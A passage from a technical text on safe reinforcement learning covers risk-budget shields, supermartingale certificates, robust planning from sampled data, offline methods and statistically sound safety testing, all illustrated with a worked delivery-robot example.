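The crudest method fixes a risk allowance for each step in advance. The allowances shrink from one step to the next and add up to at most the risk limit. The robot's run has two steps, seeing the weather and choosing a route, so the allowance for the route is at most 0.025. This rules out the short route even in dry weather, and the delivery probability is 0.70.

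It is better to keep a running balance of the risk budget. After each step, the new budget is the minimum violation probability of the new state plus whatever budget the last action left unused. Seeing the weather uses none of the budget, so the robot has a budget of 0.05 in either kind of weather. The shield allows the short route in dry weather, where its risk is 0.04, and blocks it in wet weather, where its risk is 0.20. The delivery probability is 0.83.

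In the third approach, the agent decides how to divide the budget. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the current budget b to the state. Along with each action a, the agent declares a budget b(s′) for every state s′ that could come next. The shield accepts the proposal if

```
b(s′) ≥ V_min(s′)               for every possible next state s′
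Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b
```

If the agent chooses between actions at random, the average over those actions must be at most b, so the agent may give one possible future a larger budget only by giving others a smaller one.

Before looking outside, the delivery robot has a risk budget of 0.05 and must divide it between dry and wet weather. Each kind of weather has probability 0.5, so the two budgets can total at most 0.10.

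| Budget if dry | Budget if wet | Short route when dry | Short route when wet | Delivery probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 50% | 0.725 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 50% | 40% | 0.785 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 100% | 30% | 0.845 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 25% | 0.8425 |

The best division is 0.04 and 0.06, which gives the same policy as the linear program. The agent learns this division, just as it learns which route to take, so the shield doesn't need to find it.

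Leaving the decision to the agent makes sense because the best division of the risk budget depends on the rewards, which a shield has no access to. In an example from Goodall and colleagues, the limit is 0.5 and the agent enters one of two branches, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If taking a risk is rewarded only in the rare branch, the agent should give that branch a budget of 1. If the reward for taking a risk in the common branch rises to 1,000, the agent should instead give the rare branch nothing and the common one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

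This shield is safe because the average budget over all runs can never rise above its starting value, which is the risk limit. In an unsafe state V_min is 1, so the budget there must also be 1. If a share v of runs enter an unsafe state, they contribute v to the average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore v is at most the risk limit.

In practice, V_min has to be estimated, and an estimate that is too low could let the agent enter a state where it can't keep to its budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on V_min. They also require every safe state to have at least one action for which the average bound over the next states is no higher than the current state's bound, so the agent always has a permitted action. If the bound is exact, the best policy behind the shield is the best policy within the risk limit. If the bound is slightly too high, the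 best policy behind the shield is nearly as good, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

They tested the method on small grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. Risk limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. On the grid worlds, it reached almost the highest possible reward. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an agent with no safety limit, but much more slowly on two tasks where the direct path led through lava and it had to find a way around.

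CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to respect the limits but earned less reward on every task. The comparison somewhat favors the shield, because it was built from the true transition probabilities, while the other two methods had to discover the dangers by trial and error. Even if training stays within a limit of 0.05, a delivery robot could still fall about 50 times in 1,000 training runs.

The main practical drawback is that the agent has more to learn, because it must declare a budget for every state that could come next. This is easy with two kinds of weather but hard when an action can lead to thousands of states.

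### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget shield to uncertain probabilities and proves that it is "sound and optimal". Sound means that the shield admits only safe policies, and optimal means that it admits all of them. These seem to be the two properties that Heck and colleagues prove no shield can combine.

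Unlike the shield in the impossibility proof, a budget shield has information about what the robot would do in other weather, because the budgets are declared before the weather is known. Policy A declares 0 for dry weather and 0.10 for wet, while policy B declares 0.04 and 0.06. Both declarations average 0.05, so the shield accepts them. The combination that falls with probability 0.07 would have to declare 0.04 and 0.10, which average 0.07, so the shield rejects it.

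So the shield admits every safe policy, but only if suitable budgets are declared with it. Unlike a classical shield, which works with any agent, a budget shield needs either an agent trained to declare budgets or a program that declares them on the agent's behalf. If the designer has the agent's complete policy, the program can calculate that policy's violation probability from each possible next state and declare it as the budget.

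The budget shield is the better choice for an agent that can be trained from scratch on a known model, because it keeps risk within the limit and still allows the best policy. A saturated shield suits an unfamiliar agent that tends to repeat the same situations. Relative and additive tests can reduce accidents, but they don't guarantee that a run's risk is below a particular number.

### Supermartingale certificates for continuous systems

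A budget shield needs a table of risks for every state, which is impossible when position and speed can take any value. A formula can take the place of the table. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value. The budget in the previous method is one example. To certify a continuous system, engineers look for a function B(x) of the state x that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and satisfies

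E[B(next state) | x] ≤ B(x)

in every safe state. By the same argument as for the budget, now known as Ville's inequality, the probability that a run starting from x₀ ever enters an unsafe state is at most B(x₀).

Suppose a drone is flying away from a wall. At each step it moves 0.1 metres further away on average, but gusts add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If x is the distance to the wall in metres, B(x) = e^(−5x) is a valid certificate. B is at least 1 once the drone has hit the wall (x ≤ 0). At each step, the average movement multiplies the expected value of B by e^(−0.5) and the gusts multiply it by e^(0.5), so it stays the same. A drone that starts 0.6 metres away therefore hits the wall with probability at most B(0.6) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, however long it flies. No classical shield exists for this drone, because the gusts have no upper bound.

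A shield can also use a certificate as the upper bound on risk when it tracks how much of the risk limit is left. From 1 metre away, B is about 0.007, so a risk limit of 0.05 leaves the drone about 0.043 to spare. Hovering for one step instead of moving away raises the expected value of B from 0.0067 to 0.0111. The shield can allow this and subtract the difference, 0.0044, from the amount to spare.

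Many systems have no such function, because random disturbances keep pushing the expected value up slightly. If the expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of a violation within T steps is at most B(x₀) + cT. With B(x₀) = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.02. It works only for a limited period, because it becomes useless once cT approaches 1.

Finding a suitable function is the most difficult step. Engineers usually choose a general form, such as a polynomial or a neural network, and have a computer adjust its parameters. The inequality must hold everywhere in the safe region. Checking it at a million sample points does not prove this, because it may fail between them. If the search finds no certificate, the system may still be safe, since a different form of function might have worked.

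A certificate's bound can also be wrong if its model understates the disturbances. If the gusts near the wall had a standard deviation of 0.4 metres instead of 0.2, e^(−5x) would no longer satisfy the inequality. The corresponding certificate would be e^(−1.25x), and the bound from 0.6 metres away would rise from 0.05 to 0.47.

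## Estimating the risks from data

The calculations for the delivery robot have so far used the true fall probabilities, 0.04 on the dry slope and 0.20 on the wet one. An engineer would normally have to estimate these from recorded crossings. If an estimate is too low, the robot can exceed its risk limit without any sign of a fault.

### Why observed frequencies are not enough

The obvious estimate of the risk is the share of crossings that ended in a fall. Suppose the engineer knows the dry slope well but has records of only ten wet crossings. The probability that none of them ended in a fall is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. The estimated risk on the wet slope would then be zero, so the robot would take the short route every time and fall in 12% of runs. The probability of exactly one fall is 0.27. The estimated risk would then be 0.10 instead of 0.20, so the robot would take the short route on 60% of wet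 runs and fall in 8% of all runs. The chance of getting a plan that breaks the limit of 0.05 is therefore 38%.

With more data, the robot's plan exceeds the risk limit by less, but almost as often. The best plan uses up the whole limit, so the robot exceeds it whenever the total risk is underestimated, and with plenty of data an estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. Having many actions to choose from makes this worse, because the planner favours the actions that happened to go well in the records.

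### From counts to intervals

A confidence interval replaces the single estimate with a range. After 4 falls in 100 dry crossings, the upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the fall probability at which 4 falls or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the one at which 4 falls or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. This gives a range from 0.011 to 0.099. For k falls in n crossings and an error probability of τ, the formulas are:

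```
lower end = B⁻¹(τ/2;     k,     n − k + 1)      (0 if k = 0)
upper end = B⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)          (1 if k = n)
```

B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q, and any statistics program can calculate it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval, the observed frequency plus or minus √(ln(2/τ)/2n). For the dry slope this is 0.04 ± 0.136, with an upper end of 0.176. The margin is the same for every observed frequency, so the interval is wider than necessary for rare events.

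A model has many transitions, and a guarantee requires all their intervals to be right. By Boole's inequality, if each of m intervals is wrong with probability at most τ, the probability that any is wrong is at most mτ. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 intervals are right, the engineer therefore sets τ to 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. This raises the upper end of the dry slope's interval from 0.099 to 0.18 with 100 crossings, but only from 0.044 to 0.049 with 10,000.

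### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP has sets of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. When the sets are intervals, the minimum violation probability in the worst case satisfies

V(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where P may be any set of probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. The computer finds the worst P in two steps. It first gives every next state the lower end of its interval. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous next state and moving on when that state reaches its upper end.

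For example, suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.01 to 0.10, to a risky state with probability 0.10 to 0.30, and to a harmless state with probability 0.50 to 0.90. The risk of later reaching an unsafe state from the risky state is 0.2. The lower bounds add up to 0.61. In the worst case, as much of the remaining 0.39 as the bounds allow goes to the more dangerous states first, so the unsafe state gets 0.09, the risky state 0.20 and the harmless state 0.10. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.16.

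The table shows the delivery robot's robust plan if the observed frequencies are exactly 4% and 20% and the engineer knows the rest of the model. The last two columns use the true probabilities.

| Crossings in each weather | Upper end, dry | Upper end, wet | Short route when wet | Goal | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.292 | 0.3% | 0.830 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.226 | 20% | 0.840 | 0.040 |
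| 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.208 | 27% | 0.843 | 0.047 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.040 | 0.200 | 30% | 0.845 | 0.050 |

The robot takes the short route on every dry run in all four cases. With 100 crossings, these dry runs alone could give a fall probability of 0.5 × 0.099 ≈ 0.0496, which leaves almost none of the allowed risk for wet runs. The upper end of each interval is too low with probability at most 0.025, so the two upper ends hold together with 95% confidence. The lower ends don't matter here because errors in them can't put the robot over the limit.

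The robust plan based on 10,000 crossings is nearly as good as the exact one, but collecting that data on a real slope would involve about 2,400 falls. The engineer could avoid these falls by using a simulator, but the intervals would then describe the simulator's slope rather than the real one.

### Shields built from samples

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine such intervals with a risk-budget shield. The agent's declared budgets for the next states must now average no more than the current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If every interval contains the true probability, any policy the shield allows keeps the violation probability within the limit during and after training.

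The confidence level applies to the data set rather than to individual runs. With 95% confidence and a risk limit of 0.05, up to one data set in twenty may produce a shield without any guarantee. The violation probability, averaged over all the data sets the engineer might have collected, could therefore be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.098.

Samples alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which transitions can occur or that every transition that exists has some minimum probability. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 and an action has led to the same next state in all 368 samples. The lower end of the 95% interval for that transition's probability is then above 0.99. Any other next state would have a probability below the minimum, so the program can rule it out. With a minimum of 0.001, this takes 3,688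 samples that all lead to the same next state. The same samples cannot confirm that the assumed minimum is correct.

The shields were tested on two versions each of three tasks (data streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man), with 10 to 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. Shields that used observed frequencies as probabilities often broke the limit when there were few or moderately many samples, even though the agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the limit whenever one could be built, but with too few samples the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Agents with robust shields earned low rewards when samples were few, and their rewards approached those of agents with a shield based on the true probabilities as the samples increased.

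Each result comes from only 15 test episodes and three random seeds, so the proof is better evidence than the tests for the strictest limit, 0.01. The amount of data needed is also a practical obstacle. The safety abstraction for Pac-Man, which leaves out the coins, has 4,624 states, so sampling just one action 20,000 times in each state would take more than 92 million samples. The simulator must also be able to start from any of those states.

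### Widening a known safe region

An agent without data cannot rely on a robust shield, because wide intervals make almost every action look dangerous. Safe exploration starts with a small region that the agent knows to be safe and widens it step by step. Suppose a robot tips over at a tilt of 15°, the ground where it stands tilts by 5°, and the engineer assumes that the tilt changes by at most 2° per metre. All ground within 5 metres is then safe. If the robot drives to the edge of this area and measures a tilt of 9°, it can add all ground within 3 metres of that point. The robot will never cross a ditch to reach flat ground on the other side. It may also tip over inside the region it considers safe if the tilt changes faster than the engineer assumed.

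In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues applied this idea to systems in motion. Their agent starts with a policy that is safe in a small region and a Lyapunov function, a measure similar to energy that must fall at every step for the system to settle. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error range to each prediction, predicts the next state. A state counts as safe if the Lyapunov function falls even under the worst prediction in that range. The agent collects data at the safe states where the model is least certain, and the safe region grows as the error ranges shrink. They demonstrated the method by balancing a simulated pendulum upright.

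Such guarantees depend on choosing a suitable Gaussian process and on already having a Lyapunov function, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe as hard to construct. The approach also works only if measurements taken at a safe distance can detect the hazards. The delivery robot has no such measurement, so it can learn how dangerous the wet slope is only by crossing it, and it would fall about 20 times in 100 crossings.

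### Shields that learn while acting

A recent successor in finite MDPs is the adaptive shield from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026). Two other methods use no transition model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) learns the lowest cost that can follow each action, while the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) learns how safe whole manoeuvres are.

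| Method | Known beforehand | What the theory covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive shield | States, unsafe states and possible transitions | The risk of each permitted action, with Hoeffding intervals | Correct intervals |
| ProSh | A cost signal during training | Expected discounted cost | The largest error in the learned costs |
| Option shielding | Safety rules, exact sensor readings and a set of manoeuvres | The safety estimate, not the number of violations | Correct rules and manoeuvres of limited length |

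The adaptive shield starts without data and recalculates its intervals after every 1,000 runs. It allows an action if the agent could then keep the risk over the next 100 steps to 0.05 or less, even in the worst case. If no action passes, it allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the safest action's. Like other tests of single actions, this test ignores risks the agent has already taken, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run.

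A blocked action produces no data, so the interval for its risk never narrows. If that interval is 0.10 to 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the shield could block the action forever even if its true risk is 0.10. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of steps. Without these random picks, agents missed better routes in two of the five test tasks. But a run of 100 steps then includes about five actions that the shield has not checked, so training has no safety guarantee. Their default intervals also lack a safety guarantee, but they narrow faster than Hoeffding intervals, which sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

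In one task, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. An unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs, compared with 3.9% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities. The agent with the adaptive shield earned a reward of 8.3, well below the 19.9 earned with the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, the final policy of the adaptive shield's agent was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% threshold. The agent had often visited certain profitable states, so their intervals were narrow and they looked safer than less familiar alternatives.

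The number of steps the shield looks ahead can matter even more. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, none of the runs were unsafe.

ProSh gives the agent a budget of expected cost and mixes its choice with the safest known action just enough to stay within that budget. If the agent's choice has an expected cost t, the safest action costs q and the budget is x, ProSh takes the safest action with probability (t − x)/(t − q). On a wet run, the delivery robot has a budget of 0.06. If it proposes the short route, ProSh takes the long route with probability (0.20 − 0.06)/0.20 = 0.7, as in the best plan. If the learned cost of the short route is 0.10 when the true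 cost is 0.20, that probability falls to 0.4, and the robot's risk on wet runs is 0.12, twice the budget.

The ProSh theorem bounds the expected discounted cost by the initial budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the learned costs for any state and action. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound, which makes it useless for a fall with a cost of 1. The error would have to be at most 0.00005 to add no more than 0.01, and there is no simple way to confirm such accuracy in a neural network. ProSh also gives every possible next state the same spare budget. The delivery robot would have a spare budget of 0.05 in either weather and deliver with probability 0.8425 instead of 0.845. This is why the proof that ProSh can reach the best policy covers only environments without randomness.

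ProSh did well on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10. Its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on the two speed tasks, and after an early period on the two tasks that involve driving in a circle. On the two Goal tasks, ProSh was much safer than most other methods but earned somewhat less reward than CPO. These limits apply to average cost, not to the probability of a violation.

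Option shielding judges an entire manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, so it can account for small risks that build up over several steps. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the manoeuvre towards

p × (β + (1 − β) × estimate from the next state)

where p is the probability, according to the safety rules, that the step was safe, and β is the probability that the manoeuvre ends there. The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each manoeuvre by its estimated safety and rescales the results.

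In a simulated town where the agent's car sometimes repeats its previous move, this led to 75% fewer violations during training than with a shield that checks one step at a time. When Ascari and colleagues trained the safety estimate in advance, the reduction was 98%, though gathering data for that training can involve violations. The rescaling also makes only a small correction. If the delivery robot chose each route half the time on wet runs, the shield would lower the short route's share only to 0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%. If the robot always chose the short route, the shield would change nothing.

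### Learning only from records

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of past runs, without trying any actions itself before deployment. This avoids accidents during training, but the agent can't test whether an action that looks good in the records is actually good.

One precaution is to change the old policy only where there is enough data to support an improvement, and to copy it elsewhere. This helps only if the old policy was safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore builds a robust shield from the same records and applies it to both the old policy and the new one. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known, uses Hoeffding intervals and splits a total error probability of 0.1 among the intervals. With 90% confidence, every action that passes the shield's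 test leaves the agent able to meet the required reach-avoid probability from then on. As with the adaptive shield, the test does not count risk the agent has already taken.

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four problems. The shield helped most when there was little data. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, at every amount of data, the average result of the worst 1% of shielded policies was better than the average of all unshielded ones. On Frozen Lake, shielded policies learned from few records almost always avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

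As with RAPCPO, requiring a minimum reach-avoid probability does little to prevent falls. Three of the four experiments required a probability above 0.8. Such a shield would block the delivery robot's long route, which succeeds only 70% of the time, and send it down the slope in all weather. Galesloot and colleagues note that their method also works with a rule that only forbids unsafe states, which would suit the robot better.

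*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents O3SRL, a method that limits the average cost instead. It subtracts a weighted cost from each recorded reward and trains an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. The usual Lagrangian way of adjusting the weight requires an estimate of the current policy's cost, which is unreliable when made from old records. O3SRL therefore uses a standard multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose among five possible weights after every ten training steps.

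On eight simulated driving, flying and walking tasks with a cost limit of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. In a task where a ball-shaped agent moves in a circle, it earned a normalised reward of 0.62, compared with 0.33 and 0.32 for two cautious methods that also met the limit. But each average covers only three trained policies. On one drone task, the average cost was 0.68 times the limit and the standard deviation was 1.18 times the limit. Since costs can't be negative, one policy must have had about twice the permitted cost and the other two almost none. An engineer who trained only one policy could therefore have ended up with one that exceeded the limit.

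*Divide and Conquer*, by Zhu, Ying and Wei, presents SEVPO, which uses different objectives in safe and unsafe states. It learns deliberately high estimates of future cost to decide which states are safe. In those states it maximises reward within the constraint, and elsewhere it looks for the lowest-cost way out. This avoids requiring the agent to meet a limit it can no longer meet. Zhu and colleagues report higher rewards and better safety than earlier offline methods on data sets of varying quality. They also trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot for changing surroundings using only recorded data.

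### What records cannot show

If the records contain no example of an action in a certain state, the interval for the probability of each possible result runs from 0 to 1. Robust planning then uses the worst case, while a neural network still produces an estimate based on states it treats as similar. That estimate may be good, but it can't be confirmed from the records.

Even many visits can't prove that a risk is zero. If the delivery robot completes the long route 1,000 times without a fall, the upper end of the 95% interval for the probability of a fall is still about 0.004. An engineer who sets this probability to zero in the model is relying on knowledge of the route, such as knowing that it has no drops.

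Records can also mislead when they leave out something that affected both the choice of action and its result. Suppose human operators sent the robot down the wet slope only when the ground looked firm, and it fell in 200 of 10,000 such crossings. The interval for the probability of a fall on the wet slope would be narrow, with an upper end of about 0.023. A robust plan would then allow the short route in all weather. But the new policy doesn't inspect the ground, so the robot would fall on 20% of wet runs and 12% of all runs. Collecting more of the same records would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The engineer would have to record the state of the ground as well, or choose some crossings at random in a setting where a fall does no harm.

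The same problem arises when conditions change. Intervals estimated from a robot with new tyres do not apply once the tyres are worn, unless the model includes wear. Engineers can compare recent fall rates with the old intervals, but if falls are rare, a clear difference may take a long time to appear. Until they have enough new data, they can widen the intervals or return to the long route.

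## Measuring safety and goal attainment

A policy that meets its risk limit in the calculations may still exceed it in use, because the model may be wrong or the training may have gone badly. Testers therefore have to run the trained agent many times and count how often it reaches the goal and how often it enters an unsafe state. Reporting the wrong figures or too few runs can make a dangerous or useless agent look good.

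### What a fair test records

Before the first run, the tester should write down which states are unsafe, the risk limit, the time limit and the number of runs. The policy must then stay fixed, and each run should start from a new situation drawn at random. When a test compares several methods, each should get the same training time and the same effort at tuning. The tester should then report:

- the shares of runs that reached the goal, entered an unsafe state or did neither
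- the violation probability as well as the average cost
- the number of violations during training
- how often a shield, if there is one, replaced the agent's action
- the same results with the shield switched off, in a setting where failures do no harm

Average cost and violation probability can rank two agents in opposite orders. Wagner and colleagues tested simulated swimming robots with a speed limit. Agents trained with SB-TRPO had an average cost of 0.87, compared with 0.14 for those trained with CUP, a competing method. But CUP's agents broke the speed limit in 10% of runs and SB-TRPO's in 2%, so SB-TRPO's violations must have lasted much longer.

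The intervention rate is the share of steps at which a shield replaces the agent's action, and it shows how much the agent relies on the shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) tested a shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The robot earned 1 point for each of 1,000 steps it stayed upright, plus points for forward speed. With the shield, it never fell and scored 1,000, close to the 1,005 scored by agents trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO). But the shield replaced the agent's action at every step, and the robot apparently earned nothing for moving forward, since staying upright alone was worth 1,000 points.

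Testing an agent with its shield switched off shows how it would behave if the shield failed. On the tasks where Goodall tried this, the learned policies were still unsafe at the end of training, although the same agents had no violations with the shield on.

### How a single score can mislead

Suppose a city gives its delivery robots 1 point for each delivery and subtracts 50 for each fall. The table gives the average score per run, including the score of a robot that never leaves the depot. The saving ratio in the last column is the percentage reduction in falls divided by the percentage reduction in deliveries, both compared with always taking the short route.

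| Policy | Goal | Fall | Points | Within the limit of 0.05? | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Always long | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | Yes | 4.9 |
| Short only when dry | 0.83 | 0.02 | −0.17 | Yes | 14.7 |
| Short when dry, and on 90% of wet runs | 0.875 | 0.11 | −4.63 | No | 14.7 |
| Always short | 0.88 | 0.12 | −5.12 | No | – |

The parked robot scores higher than one that makes 83 deliveries in 100 runs and stays well within the risk limit. This ranking is correct if a fall does 50 times as much harm as a delivery does good. But the city then has to defend the number 50, and the score alone doesn't show how much the ranking depends on it. A robot that delivers in 33% of runs and falls in 1% would also score −0.17.

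A common alternative is to rank policies by reward but exclude any that exceed the limit. This puts the parked robot last among the acceptable policies. However, it accepts a policy with a fall probability of 0.049 and excludes one with a fall probability of 0.051, although telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of runs. Like a CMDP, it also gives no credit for staying well below the limit.

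Wagner and colleagues use a score that counts the reward of any run with a violation as 0. For the delivery robot, this score equals the delivery probability, because a fall ends the run. It therefore ranks "always short" first and counts a fall as no worse than getting stranded. When rewards are negative, a violation improves the score. On a task where a robot pushes a box, agents trained with a Lagrangian method had an average reward of −0.47, and counting the 41% of runs with a violation as 0 raised it to −0.29.

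A trade-off curve shows goal attainment and safety without combining them. The tester trains agents under several safety limits and plots the goal rate against the violation probability. This is the most informative option when nobody has settled on a limit, but it requires many more training runs. Each point is usually an average over several trained agents, so an unusually dangerous agent may not show up on the curve. If two methods' curves cross, neither method is better overall. Testers may also be tempted to pick the best-looking point after seeing the results, and that point then needs a fresh test.

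The saving ratio comes from Papadopoulos and Vouros, who use it to choose the best method on each task. It measures how efficiently an agent gives up reward for safety, not how safe the agent ends up. In the table, a robot that falls on 11% of runs has the same ratio as one that falls on 2%. In one of their driving tasks, a version of an earlier method scored higher than their own method (1.16 against 0.54) even though its average cost was 179 rather than 57. In another, an agent with an average reward of −14 scored 0.51, higher than the 0.26 of an agent with a slightly positive average reward. The ratio also depends on the comparison agent, since an unsafe one makes every saving look larger.

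They also calculate a pessimistic version that adds one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracts one from each average reward. In this version, an imitation-learning method's 9% reduction in cost becomes a 23% increase. The correction rightly penalises unreliable methods, but a standard deviation calculated from only three trained agents is a rough estimate.

For most purposes, it is better to report the three outcome rates and a stated risk limit than any combined score, because readers can calculate such scores from the rates but can't recover the rates from a score.

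### How many runs a claim needs

If a robot falls with probability p, it completes n independent runs without a fall with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this is below 0.05, a clean test would be surprising for a robot with that risk. The tester can then claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below p. The required number of clean runs is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs needed if none fails |
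|---|---|
| Risk under 0.05 | 59 |
| Risk under 0.01 | 299 |
| Risk under 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Risk under 0.0001 | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, n clean runs show that the risk is below about 3/n. Fifteen clean runs show only that the risk is below about 0.18. A robot that falls on one run in ten, twice the limit of 0.05, would complete fifteen clean runs about 21% of the time.

A good robot can also fail a short test. Under "short only when dry", the delivery robot's fall probability is 0.02, well within the limit. But it completes 59 runs without a fall only about 30% of the time. A longer test can allow some falls and still support the same claim:

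| Falls allowed | Runs needed to claim a risk under 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 10 | 336 |

With 336 runs and up to 10 falls allowed, the same robot passes about 92% of the time. The robot whose risk equals the limit of 0.05 passes at most 5% of the time, however long the test is. A designer who needs to prove by testing that a robot is within its limit should therefore aim for a risk well below it.

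The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance and can't start again after seeing a fall in the 40th run. A robot with a risk of exactly 0.05 passes the 59-run test about 5% of the time, but if an engineer tests ten such robots, the probability that at least one passes is about 39%. Testing version after version until one passes raises the probability in the same way.

Comparing two robots takes more runs than checking one against a limit. A tester needs about 1,140 runs of each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between fall probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04.

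Shields that check actions by simulation face the same problem at every step. To be 99% confident that an action's risk is below 0.00001, a shield needs about 460,000 simulations of that action that never reach an unsafe state. (Goodall uses the same formula but gives 46,000, which is ten times too low.) The shield in that study avoids the problem by calculating the risk from a formula instead of by simulation.

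### Simulating rare failures

Ordinary testing takes too long to measure very small risks, even in a simulator. Rare-event simulation makes failures common and then corrects the risk estimate for their increased frequency.

One method, importance sampling, changes the probabilities in the simulator. Suppose the delivery robot falls exactly when a gust and a wheel slip coincide. These events are independent and each has probability 0.01 per run, so the probability of a fall is 0.0001. The tester raises both probabilities to 0.5, and the simulated robot falls in about a quarter of runs. Each fall counts as (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004 of a fall, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001. With 1,000 simulations, the standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 3.3 million runs for the same precision.

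Another method, called splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose 5% of runs bring the robot to the edge of the pavement, 2% of those take it over the kerb, and 10% of those end in a fall. The probability of a fall is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001. The simulator saves the robot's state whenever a run completes a stage, and starts many new runs from the saved states. With 1,000 runs per stage, about 50, 20 and 100 would complete their stage, enough for a rough estimate of each factor. In 3,000 ordinary runs, there would probably be no falls.

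Both methods require the tester to know roughly how failures happen. A test that makes gusts and slips common will probably miss a fall caused by a rare brake fault. Splitting doesn't help with a failure that comes without warning, because there are no earlier stages to save. Both estimates also depend on the simulator's accuracy. If real slips are ten times as common as simulated ones, the true fall probability is ten times the estimate, however many simulations the tester runs.

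### Testing under changed conditions

A measured fall rate applies to the mix of conditions in the test. The robot that takes the short route on every dry run and 30% of wet ones falls with probability 0.05 when half the days are wet. In a month when 80% are wet, the probability is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.056. If half the days are wet but worn tyres double the risk on the slope in both kinds of weather, the probability is 0.10.

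Testers should therefore report results separately for each condition. An average can hide a weakness: a robot that falls in half its runs in one condition out of ten, and never in the others, has an average fall probability of only 0.05. A buyer in a wetter city can also use the separate results to recalculate the overall risk. But each condition needs its own runs, so supporting the claim that the risk is below 0.05 in all ten conditions takes at least 590 runs in total, and more if the tester wants to be 95% confident in all ten claims at once.

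Useful changes to test include heavier loads, poorer grip, delayed controls, and noisy or stuck sensors. These should be tested one at a time to find out which matter, and then in combination, because two faults that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A computer can also search for the conditions that cause the most failures. This helps find faults to repair, but the failure rate during the search does not estimate the risk in normal use.

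### Variation between trained agents

Training depends on random numbers, which determine the network's starting values and the actions the agent tries. Engineers control them with a number called a seed. Using the same training method with a different seed can produce a very different policy, so testing one policy thousands of times reveals little about the method.

Suppose four out of five trained robots never fall and the fifth falls in 25% of runs. The average fall rate is 5%, but no robot has that rate. A company that trains and deploys only one robot has a one in five chance of getting the one that falls.

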